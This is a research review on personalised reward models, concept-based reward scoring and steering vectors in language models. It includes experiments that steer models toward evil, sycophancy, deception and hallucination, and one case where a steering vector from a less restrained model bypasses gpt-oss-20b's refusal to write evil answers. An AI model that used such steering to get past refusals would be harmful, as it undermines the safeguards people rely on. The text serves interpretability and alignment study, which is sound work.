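How much weight endorsement deserves depends on how accurately people can report what drives their choices. The most favourable evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The reported weights correlated with weights fitted to the choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices were less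 accurate than the person, so people were not only inferring the weights from their own choices.

Other studies found less self-knowledge. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, parents' ratings of what matters in a school correlated only 0.39 on average with the weights inferred from their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, had 50 people choose which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. Participants ranked urgency as most important, but the effort of writing the email drove their choices, and urgency had no overall effect. Weights based on the stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on behaviour 61.3%.

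Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. Urgency's average rank was 2.06 and effort's was 2.18, so people ranked them almost equally. Urgency may also have mattered in opposite ways, since participants were more willing to hand over urgent emails if they were routine than if they were new. An average over both kinds would hide this difference.

The wording of the question may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that were on the screen during every choice, whereas people who rate a chatbot's answers see only text. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,396 participants in the PRISM dataset, who stated how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, before rating responses. Participants who prioritised a quality favoured responses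 from models that other people perceived as strong on it, but did not favour responses that scored higher on a measure of it computed from the text.

Specific requests were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings. This matters for named axes because a direction in a text embedding is also computed from the text. Someone can sincerely agree that they value factual answers while the axis called "factuality" measures something else. Such a mismatch is less likely with a claim about length.

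### Reward models with a fixed list of names

Some reward models also start from named qualities, but they compute the score from those qualities alone. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses 13 features chosen in advance, including helpfulness, factuality and readability. A language model rates each response from 1 to 10 on every feature, and logistic regression combines the ratings and the response's length into one score.

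Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and the language model Claude 2 compared the pick with a random response from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the pick won 74% of the time when the reward model used features scored by the model Flan-T5, and 59% when it was an ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5 and trained on the same data. With GPT-3.5 scoring the features, the pick won 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a reward model trained on much more data. The paper did not report accuracy on held-out human choices.

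Most of the gain came from using a language model to rate responses rather than from the list of names, since a single helpfulness score from Flan-T5 already won 71%. The restriction did seem to make the score harder to exploit. In a test where another reward model supplied the true scores, the Flan-T5 version tracked them more closely than the ordinary model did as the best response was picked from more and more candidates (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.67).

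The weights are harder to trust. On the same dataset, readability had a weight of +0.18 with GPT-3.5 as the scorer and −0.12 with Flan-T5. Their readability scores may measure different things. The features also overlap, so the regression can move weight from one to another with little effect on its predictions. In either case, the weights don't show whether people like readable answers.

A concept bottleneck model learns to predict the named qualities itself, and computes its output only from those predictions. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, applied this to rewards with

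r(x,y) = g(x)·f(x,y)

where f gives a response's scores on ten concepts and g gives the weights of those concepts for the prompt x. An honest answer can thus count for more in one conversation than in another. ArmoRM, which *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes, works in a similar way with 19 objectives.

Laguna and colleagues' experiments cannot show how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy. GPT-4o labelled which response was better on each of ten concepts, and the researchers calculated the overall preference as a weighted sum of those labels. The concepts were therefore guaranteed to be sufficient to determine the preference, but they may not be sufficient for real human choices. The study also didn't compare the bottleneck with an ordinary reward model. Its main finding is that requesting the concept labels expected to be most informative improved the concept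 predictions faster than requesting random ones.

*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) gives a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by relying on named concepts. A language model read pairs of responses and proposed concepts that might explain the choices between them, then marked which response in each new pair fitted each concept better. A logistic regression on these marks predicted about 66% of choices across eight domains, compared with 66.0% for the best language-model judge and 65.8% for a Llama model fine-tuned on the same data. Using named concepts lost essentially no accuracy here, but there were only 2,800 training examples, and small datasets favour models with few weights. On the larger datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, named features did much worse than a fine-tuned reward model.

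Calderon and colleagues also tested their concepts by telling a language model to write responses that followed the four concepts with the largest weights for a particular AI judge. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge and GPT-4o-mini the writer, the judge preferred these to ordinary responses in 76.2% of comparisons, compared with 51.5% for responses that followed four random concepts. The names must therefore describe qualities that influence this judge. They did not run this test on people, and they caution that their regression does not establish causes.

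Research on images suggests that a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is good. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports matching or exceeding the accuracy of ordinary image classifiers with relatively few concepts. An incomplete list is a bigger problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) includes a benchmark that leaves out a concept the task needs. None of the concept-based models beat an ordinary network on it, even when the listed concepts were perfectly corrected.

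A learned bottleneck can also hide a missing concept. If training rewards both accurate concept scores and accurate predictions of choices, the "safety" score can pick up some information about length, because that helps predict the choices. Laguna and colleagues warn about this kind of leakage. It would improve the model's accuracy while making the concept names less accurate descriptions of the scores, so the scores need a closer look when a bottleneck causes no loss of accuracy. One check is to have a judge score new responses from the concept descriptions alone, substitute those scores for the learned ones, and measure how much accuracy drops.

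## Whether differences between people have readable axes

A model with a fixed list of concepts can weight them differently for each person, but someone has to choose the concepts beforehand. Low-rank personal reward models instead learn the axes of disagreement from many people's choices, much as matrix factorization learns film factors from ratings. If they succeed, their axes describe how people differ, which a single reward head cannot do.

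### Shared axes and personal weights

These models have the form used earlier to explain rotation freedom. Everyone shares the K axes in the columns of V, and each person u has K weights, wᵤ, so a response's score for that person is φ(x,y)·(Vwᵤ). "Low-rank" means that K is small. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, separate reward heads for 1,000 people would need 4.1 million weights, while eight shared directions and eight weights per person need about 41,000. Fitting a new person requires learning only the K weights, with V fixed, so a few choices might be enough. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a similar model that adapts to a new user from a few dozen ranked pairs.

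*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so each person's reward function is a weighted average of K basic reward functions. On PRISM, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for a single shared model. Although each person supplied fewer than four training choices on average, LoRe did just as well on people whose choices were not used to learn the basic functions as on people whose choices were.

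Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allowed negative weights and named their axes. They used language models to simulate 84 people, each of whom had two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as a taste for verbose or for concise answers, and expressed 100 preferences. GPT-4 then labeled each learned axis based on the responses at both ends. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", closely resembled the attributes used to generate the data.

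This result shows that a factor model can find readable axes of disagreement when people differ along a few such axes. Shenfeld and colleagues ordered the axes by variance, which recovers the original attributes only if those attributes vary independently and by different amounts. They could not repeat this on the original PRISM data because its participants wrote their own prompts and so did not judge the same responses. Instead, they had language models supply 50 judgements per prompt.

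The axes, which were learned from simulated people, were also tested on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer's first 15 choices were used to estimate their weight on each axis. In 15 more comparisons, volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But the personalised responses may have been better for everybody. If most volunteers liked concise answers, for instance, a response fitted to one volunteer would also have pleased the others. Showing volunteers some responses fitted to another person would have tested whether the fit to the individual mattered.

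### Axes that detected square brackets

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code to compare it with their own method. It predicted about 98% of held-out choices, far more than should be expected for people's choices between chatbot answers. The code had stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a Python list, which put square brackets and quotation marks around the text. The model could therefore identify the chosen response from the formatting alone.

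Every embedding difference δ therefore contained the same component, pointing from text with brackets to text without. The held-out pairs contained it too, because the same code had prepared them. All K columns of V converged on this direction, so they detected brackets instead of representing K different axes of preference. Each person's weights add up to one, and any such blend of identical columns is the same column, so everyone ended up with the same preference direction.

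When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses alike, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the public reward model that supplied the embeddings. LoRe can pull its axes towards the original reward head, but the code had loaded a column from an internal layer of the network instead. They corrected this too.

The bracket axis would have passed two of the usual tests, because it predicted unseen choices and would reappear in any refit. Comparing the accuracy of each person's direction with that of someone else's would have revealed the problem, since both would score 98%. Another good check is to randomly select which response is labeled "chosen" before the code formats the pair. Accuracy should then drop to 50%, but here it would have stayed near 98%.

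It is unclear exactly how the fault affected the published results. LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM was 71%, not 98%, and brackets should have helped the shared model just as much. But LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues that the fault had affected their figures, and in an independent rerun, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026, *One Adapts to Any*) found much smaller gains.

| Percentage of held-out choices predicted | Shared model | LoRe |
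|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 62.5 | 71.0 |
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues | 64.4 | 63.0 |
| Reddit summaries, Bose and colleagues | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Reddit summaries, Cai and colleagues | 68.1 | 68.6 |

The Reddit data come from 40 annotators who compared summaries of posts. The table gives results with 150 training pairs from each annotator whose comparisons helped train V. In the rerun, LoRe does slightly worse than the shared model on PRISM, and its lead on Reddit is smaller than the variation between random splits.

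### Separating shared preferences from personal ones

The method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, Reward Basis Decomposition, applies the split wᵤ = w̄ + dᵤ to these weights, so each person's direction is Vw̄ + Vdᵤ. Training maximises the average log-probability of the observed choices minus the penalty

λ₁‖Vw̄‖² + λ₂ (1/N) Σᵤ ‖Vdᵤ‖²

where N is the number of people. The choices alone do not determine the split, because adding a constant to w̄ and subtracting it from every dᵤ changes no prediction. The penalties settle it, as they settle the neutral point in Community Notes. With the values used in the main analysis of the shared direction, λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 10, the average deviation works out at a thousandth of the shared direction. So Vw̄ is in effect the average person's direction.

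Eldagla and colleagues report only the products Vw̄ and Vdᵤ because rotation can change the columns of V but not these products. For anyone who needs separate axes of disagreement, they suggest finding the principal axes of the deviations Vdᵤ and applying varimax. This gives the same axes however V is rotated.

The method also allows negative weights, so people with opposite tastes can share a column. A version with a single column predicted 89% of simulated people's choices, while LoRe predicted 51% with one column and 89% with two.

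To measure what the personal part contributes, Eldagla and colleagues set every dᵤ to zero and record the change in accuracy. They also score each person's choices with another person's direction.

### Planted preferences and real ones

A finding of no personal differences means little unless the method can find them when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues therefore built 60 simulated people, each of whom likes some of ten concepts and dislikes others. All 60 judged the same pool of 1,200 responses, because with separate responses for each person, a single shared direction could have done well just by detecting whom a response was written for. In 37% of the distinct pairs of responses, at least two people disagreed about which was better.

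In a second control, they planted a preference in PRISM's own embeddings. They chose a direction, removed the existing preference along it, and made half the people favour one end and half the other. The table shows the share of held-out choices that each kind of direction predicts when the planted preference lies along a randomly drawn direction.

| | One direction for everyone | Each person's own direction |
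|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM, with planted preference | 57% | 88% |
| PRISM, nothing planted | 57% | 54% |

Over four runs on simulated people, a person's own direction beat another person's by 40 percentage points on average. On the real choices in PRISM and Community Alignment, the advantage was about zero.

In the main analysis of Community Alignment, which used 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each, personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. Removing the penalty on deviations did not help, and neither did keeping only the people with at least 200 or 250 pairs. For 60 new people, the shared direction predicted 66.6% of choices. Adding a personal deviation lowered this to 65.4% when it was learned from five of the person's choices, and to 66.1% when it was learned from 50. PRISM, with about 15 held-out pairs per person, showed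 no reliable gain either.

These results make it unlikely that people in either dataset differ as strongly as in the controls, but a real taste for formality or humour could be far weaker than any preference planted in this test. Even the weakest planted preference added a component half as long as the typical embedding difference, or about 20% of the squared length of the altered difference. By comparison, the 15 named axes that Wojtowicz and colleagues built for language-model responses together covered only 6.2% of the variance.

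Even a strong preference did not always yield an accurate axis. When Eldagla and colleagues made the planted signal eight times stronger, the measured alignment between the learned subspace and the planted direction fell from 0.67 to 0.10, for reasons they do not explain. The model still predicted 83% of choices and assigned every person to the right group. In the tests with simulated people, the method matched only about half of them to their own planted direction rather than somebody else's.

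### Naming the shared direction

The deviations made no detectable contribution, so everything useful that the model learned about Community Alignment lies in the shared direction. This direction predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the original reward head. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with eleven concept vectors and found seven cosines larger than chance would produce. The largest were 0.077 for confidence and 0.065 for helpfulness. These are tiny, since a cosine of 0.077 accounts for only 0.6% of the direction's squared length. The concept vectors also vary with the language model that wrote the example texts.

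A small cosine is also weaker evidence against a name than it seems. Suppose embedding differences have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another. The directions (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995) point almost opposite ways, with a cosine of −0.98. But real pairs' scores along them have a correlation of +0.98, because nearly all the variation lies along the first axis, where the two directions have the same component.

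The real data show something similar. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 annotators into two halves and fitted each half separately, the shared directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92. One half's direction also came within 0.2 points of the other half's own direction at predicting that other half's choices. Because different vectors can represent nearly the same preference, correlating a concept's scores with the shared direction's scores on real responses would test a proposed name for the direction better than measuring the angle between the vectors.

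Any name for a direction would also need to specify the dataset. The shared direction from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, below the original reward head's 63.6%.

### A clear difference over lists and paragraphs

Movva and colleagues did find a readable difference between people in Community Alignment. They reused their regression on one named feature at a time, but let the slope βₐ differ from one annotator to the next:

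P(A chosen) = σ(α + βₐz + γℓ), with βₐ drawn from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ

As before, z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in length. A large τ means annotators differ a lot in how they respond to the feature.

| Feature | Average effect β | Spread between people τ |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative prose, not an itemised list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Practical suggestions without ethical or philosophical reframing | 0.39 | 0.22 |
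| Sustainability and eco-friendly options | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| No discussion of food or cooking | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Most annotators preferred lists, but the model estimates that 18% preferred paragraphs. By the same kind of calculation, about 10% favoured responses that mention sustainability. Estimates of τ, the amount of disagreement over a feature, were strongly correlated between separate halves of the annotators, so the ranking of features by disagreement seems reproducible.

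To test whether this helps prediction, Movva and colleagues fitted a general model to the people with the fewest annotations. For each of the others, they used up to 16 conversations to adjust only the weight on paragraphs versus lists. This raised the AUC on that person's remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. When they used only a few conversations, choosing ones whose responses differed strongly in format gave larger gains.

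Part of the gain may come from differences between groups rather than individuals. People who annotate a lot may differ from those who annotate little, and a separate adjustment for each person would correct for that too. Movva and colleagues also seem to have chosen the feature using some of the people they tested it on, which would make the result look slightly better.

### Why both results can hold

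The choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain the conflict. Accuracy changes only when the predicted winner changes, while AUC also rises when the probabilities are better ordered. But by a standard normal approximation, an AUC gain of 1.1 points corresponds to about 0.8 points of accuracy, several times the uncertainty that Eldagla and colleagues report. Their model would probably have shown a gain if it had picked up the difference over lists.

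The models had very different tasks, though. Movva and colleagues already had a paragraphs-or-lists axis, which their autoencoder had learned only from differences between responses, so they needed to estimate just one number per person. Eldagla and colleagues had to learn both the axes and several weights per person from the choices of 200 people. With 20 directions, V alone has about 82,000 entries.

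The priors differ as well. Movva and colleagues assumed that a person's weight on this feature is normally distributed around the average with width τ, and they fixed the weights on all other features at their averages. Reward Basis Decomposition penalises deviations equally in every direction. A weak penalty lets in noise in every direction, while a strong one shrinks the real difference over lists along with the noise. Testing on new people doesn't avoid this problem, because the search is limited to the columns of V. If training kept deviations close to zero, nothing would have pushed V to include an axis on which people differ.

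The two teams also used different embeddings and different samples of annotators, so these explanations are conjecture. A direct test would express the axis for lists as a direction in the reward model's embedding space and fit a personal weight along it for each of the same 200 people. If accuracy rose, the data contained this difference between people and Reward Basis Decomposition had missed it.

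Eldagla and colleagues say that their null result does not rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embeddings encode differently. For example, a single direction may poorly represent the preferences of someone who wants lists for recipes but paragraphs for personal advice. The result also cannot cover tastes for qualities that hardly vary among the available responses.

Inconsistent choices make all such differences harder to find. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat comparisons after three days. They chose the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If the noise in the two sessions was equal and independent, even a perfect model of each person could predict at most about 85% of the strong choices and 71% of the slight ones. These limits are only a rough guide because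 the sample is small and the task concerned chatbots' use of memory.

### Other tests on real people

Cai and colleagues' model does slightly better than the ones they reran. It uses only two basic reward functions and learns starting weights that can be adapted to a new person from a few choices. On PRISM it predicted 65.3% of choices, compared with 64.4% for the shared model, but about half of that gain came from using embeddings from a newer reward model. With the older embeddings, it scored 64.9%. On Reddit, where each person supplied more choices, it gained 1.2 points with the older embeddings. Its accuracy on new people rose as they supplied more examples, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from adapting to each person.

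More data per person does not always make predictions more accurate. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) studied models that predict individual annotators' opinions of texts. The models were more accurate for annotators who agreed with others, but not significantly more accurate for those who had supplied more annotations. One would expect this if such models mostly learn shared opinions.

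In the largest test, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned two years after rating responses to judge models fitted to them. Like the reward models above, the personalised language model combined a shared bank of vectors using a separate set of weights for each person. It placed the weighted combination before the prompt as ten artificial word embeddings. Participants talked to four models without knowing which was which: the personalised model, one trained on everybody's preferences together, an unmodified one, and one with a written description of the participant in its instructions.

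On a 100-point scale, training on everybody's preferences raised ratings by 4.33 points over the unmodified model, and personal weights added another 1.46. The 1.46-point gain was statistically significant, but people did not rank either trained model first significantly more often than the other. Changing tastes are unlikely to be the main reason the gain was small, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written about their preferences two years earlier still applied.

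Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. Given a participant's profile and real conversations, it picked their favourite of the four models 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. The simulation still came close to the right overall ranking of the models. Simulated people, like those Shenfeld and colleagues used, may therefore be adequate for studying average preferences but misrepresent how individuals differ.

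*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) builds its pairs from written criteria for what each user wants, not from simulated choices. A model can score well on it by following those criteria, without predicting the less consistent choices that people actually make.

None of the four models in the PRISM-X experiment used another participant's weights. If people had rated such a model as highly as their own, the extra 1.46 points would reflect a generally better model, and the gain would involve no personal differences to interpret.

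## Concept vectors and steering directions in language models

Researchers can test a personal reward direction only against the choices people make. With a direction inside a language model, they can also run an experiment by adding it to the model's hidden state and checking whether the model's answers change in the way the direction's label implies.

### From a trait to a vector

The best-known method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which built directions for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). It starts from a written description of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's five steps.

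1. A language model writes instructions that ask for the trait, instructions that ask for its opposite, and questions that should bring out the difference. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
2. The model under study answers 20 questions under five versions of each instruction. An evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet.
3. Another language model acts as judge and scores every answer from 0 to 100, once for the intended behaviour and once for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the same recipe, keeps answers that score at least 50 on both.
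4. For each remaining answer, a program averages the hidden state over the words of the answer at one layer. The persona vector v is the average for answers with the trait minus the average for answers with its opposite.
5. The researchers add αv to the hidden state while the model answers new questions, and the judge scores those answers for the trait.

The measured effect is the rise in the trait score over the model's unsteered answers.

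### What a successful intervention shows

Suppose the humorous answers used to build a vector v are also more informal than the serious ones. A direction that separates the two sets will correlate with humour even if the model uses it only to control how formal its tone is. Steering tests this by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the activation's position along v. If the model starts to joke, something in v must cause the later layers to produce jokes, which a correlation alone could not establish.

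The concept a steering vector v is named after may be only part of v. If v is the sum of a humour direction and an informality direction, steering makes the answers both funnier and more casual, and a judge who scores only humour will report a success. A name can also be too broad. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the answers used to build their "evil" vectors by motive, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister. Few answers involved harm done over a bruised ego or for an ideal, so the vectors mostly represent harm as a means to an end and harm for pleasure.

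A strong push in any direction can change a model's answers, so steering experiments need a random direction for comparison. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models towards "unknown" while they answered factual questions. The random direction changed the models' next-word predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount as the "unknown" direction. In the table, an error is uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts and never gave the correct answer. It is recoverable if at least one of those attempts was correct.

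| Share of errors that changed, in percentage points | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors that became "I don't know", steered | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| The same, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Recoverable errors that became correct, steered | +11 | +3 | +3 |
| The same, random direction | +6 | +6 | +9 |

The vector clearly makes the models abstain more often. In the third row, it corrected about as many errors as a random direction did, and each model had only 33 to 71 recoverable errors, so these results don't show that the vector also helps the models recall facts.

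Even a well-controlled success does not single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that for small α, steering changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each number in the hidden state. If Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The argument resembles the one for rotation freedom, but it has a gap. J differs from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to be harmless for all of them, and the proof does not guarantee that such a vector exists. In practice, many directions may come close. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to v, the trait scores changed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average.

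They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations, for five traits in two models. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the effects on the trait never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. This comparison is less convincing, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If both vectors steered the traits, about half of the ten components should have pushed the trait the wrong way. Probably neither vector moved the traits much, which would also make the test with perpendicular vectors easy to pass.

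Better evidence comes from vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted early in a model's training. The earliest had a cosine of about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining, but early vectors still steered the finished chatbot. A cosine of 0.3 means that 91% of the early vector's squared length is perpendicular to the later vector, so the part that steers the chatbot may be small.

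### Detecting a trait and producing it

*Persona Vectors* also used its directions to screen training data. For each training prompt, the method compares the response in the data with the one the model would have written. If the responses in the data lie much further towards the "evil" end of v than the model's own, training on them will probably make the model more evil. This use requires v to detect a trait in existing text, which is a different task from producing the trait.

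Detecting a trait and steering it can require different directions. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is the trait plus the text's length, and the second is the length. The direction (1, −1) detects the trait perfectly because the length cancels out. But the trait changes only the first number, so the right direction for steering is (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would also change the length.

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole family of directions between these two extremes:

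w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the averages of the two sets of texts, as in a persona vector, and Σ is the covariance within each set. A small λ makes the direction give less weight to dimensions along which texts vary for unrelated reasons. With a very large λ, the direction becomes Δμ. The table gives ranges over three models, with every direction tested at the same level of side effect.

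| | Best detector | Mean difference Δμ |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting truthfulness or sentiment (AUC) | 0.96–0.98 | 0.60–0.89 |
| Steering truthfulness, relative to Δμ | 21–64% | 100% |
| Steering sentiment, relative to Δμ | 99–111% | 100% |

For sentiment, a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than Δμ, but this advantage shrank or vanished when detection and steering used the same texts. The best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best detector in all six combinations of model and concept.

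Persona vectors are mean differences, so they are better suited to steering than to screening. Averaging over a large data set removes some of the noise, but a direction adjusted for covariance would probably flag individual bad examples more accurately. The result also complicates comparisons between concept vectors and reward directions. A reward direction is used to score embeddings, as a detector is, so one that rewarded only confidence could still have a low cosine similarity with the confidence vector.

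### Reliability, side effects and prompting

An alternative to steering is to ask the model for the trait. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared the two methods for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using steering vectors built by the persona recipe. These are the average trait scores out of 100.

| | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
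| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting for general dispositions and much worse where the model needed specific knowledge. It also made answers less relevant and less coherent. Relevance averaged 44 with steering, compared with 79 and 82 for the two prompted models, and coherence averaged 49, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials and may include steering strengths that nobody would use in practice. As the steering strength α grew, the trait usually became stronger and then weaker, while coherence fell throughout.

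Some of the apparent successes may also be damaged output. Steering produced a hallucination score more than 60 points higher than prompting did, but a judge could easily mistake an incoherent answer for a hallucinated one.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered two models on 53 traits. The traits that rose most included hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, barely moved. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly brings out departures from a model's default behaviour. The scale partly guarantees this result, since a trait that starts at 90 cannot rise by more than 10 points. Steering such traits downwards would be a fairer test, but they did not do this systematically, nor did they compare their vectors with random ones.

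Steering a model toward two traits at once can weaken the effect on both. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in one model. In 40 pairs, both traits scored over 20 points lower than when steered alone, and all 40 combined two traits that the model does not show by default. The vectors may interfere with each other, or applying two at full strength may disrupt the model too much for it to produce sensible text.

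A failed extraction does not prove that a direction is missing. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write evil answers, so the extraction method had nothing to average. A vector from a less restrained version of the model still raised its evil score to an average of 62, but the effect varied widely from answer to answer, with a standard deviation of 44.

Such variation is common. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 behaviours and found steering more reliable when the individual differences behind a vector pointed in similar directions and when the two sets of examples were well separated along it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link across model families. Bas and Novak found no link (r = −0.05), but they measured separation as the raw gap between the two sets, without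 dividing by the spread within each set. The findings are compatible, because a large gap helps little if the examples are scattered even more widely.

### One name, two generating models

A language model usually writes the texts used to compute a concept vector, and the choice of model affects the vector. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models the same instructions to write contrasting texts for six concepts. They then compared the resulting vectors with each other and with vectors computed from separate halves of each model's texts.

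| Concept | Cosine between the two models | Cosine between halves, for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 and 0.945 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972 and 0.952 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971 and 0.942 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 and 0.986 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990 and 0.981 |
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 and 0.981 |
| Average | 0.667 | about 0.95 |

The agreement between halves rules out noise as the explanation. Each model writes "confident" text in its own consistent way. For repetition, the cosine is even negative, although both sets of texts were correct on inspection. Testing a vector built from one model's texts only on more texts from that model would not reveal this difference.

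This matters for the name of the shared reward direction in Community Alignment, whose cosines with the concept vectors had sizes of about 0.03 to 0.08 where they exceeded chance. Eldagla and colleagues note that these are far below 0.667, but the two figures measure different things. A better way to judge the problem is to split the second model's vector c′ into a part along the first model's vector c and a perpendicular part n, all of length one. If ρ is the cosine between c and c′, a reward direction w of length one satisfies

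w·c′ = ρ(w·c) + √(1 − ρ²)(w·n)

For confidence, ρ is 0.758 and w·c is 0.077, so the first term is 0.058. If n were a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the second term would typically be about 0.01, and the alignment would remain. But n contains whatever distinguishes one model's confident texts from the other's, perhaps sentence length, and annotators may care about that. If w had a cosine of 0.1 with n, the second term would be 0.065, larger than the first. When Eldagla and colleagues switched to the other model's vectors, the concepts kept the same order, but diversity no longer exceeded chance.

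*PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering stays effective whichever model writes the contrasting prompts. This is consistent with the cosines, since Braun also found that vectors from different types of prompt pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well. The experiments also differ in what the other model writes. In the persona recipe, it writes only the instructions and the model under study writes the answers, whereas Eldagla and colleagues' generating models wrote the texts.

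A library of concepts can also contain far fewer distinct directions than names. Eldagla and colleagues measured this with the effective rank,

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the set of vectors divided by the sum of all of them. Eleven perpendicular vectors of equal length would have an effective rank of 11, and eleven identical ones a rank of 1. Their eleven concepts had a rank of 3.48, with safety and values at a cosine of 0.98.

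The original reward head's cosines with nine of the eleven concepts have absolute values between 0.36 and 0.49, including helpfulness (0.49), factuality (0.46), values (0.44) and safety (0.42). One general direction from bad to good answers could produce most of these cosines, so they may not be separate findings about what the model rewards. Eldagla and colleagues assembled a more varied set of twelve concepts for their simulated people, but its effective rank was still only 5.19.

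### Which features preference training uses

A persona vector is fixed before anyone uses it. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, instead let preference training decide what to steer. They froze a Gemma 2 model and a public sparse autoencoder, and trained a small add-on network, called an adapter, that reads the hidden state h and outputs a list s of changes to the autoencoder's features. Most entries of s are zero. The model then continues with

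h ← h + Ds

where the columns of D are the feature directions. Training adjusts the adapter until the model gives preferred responses a higher probability per word than rejected ones, by a set margin. Because the adapter can act only through features that have descriptions, researchers can see which ones it uses.

A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. Alignment features concerned ethics, safety and honesty, and style features concerned markdown, lists and punctuation. Agreement with human labels was moderate to good, at 0.448 to 0.764 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's changes to each category and measured the training loss, where lower is better.

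| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without changes to either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Both adapters relied much more on style than on ethics, safety or honesty. In the larger model, however, more than half of the improvement remained with both categories switched off, which means that much of what the adapter learned falls outside them.

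The results also describe what these adapters did, which may differ from what is needed to fit the preference data. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not change style features, the loss rose to 3.90 in the small model but only to 2.62 in the large one. The large model could apparently satisfy the preferences almost as well without changing those features. Scores on TruthfulQA rose slightly in the large model, from 62.1 to 62.8, and more in the small one, from 56.1 to 60.1.

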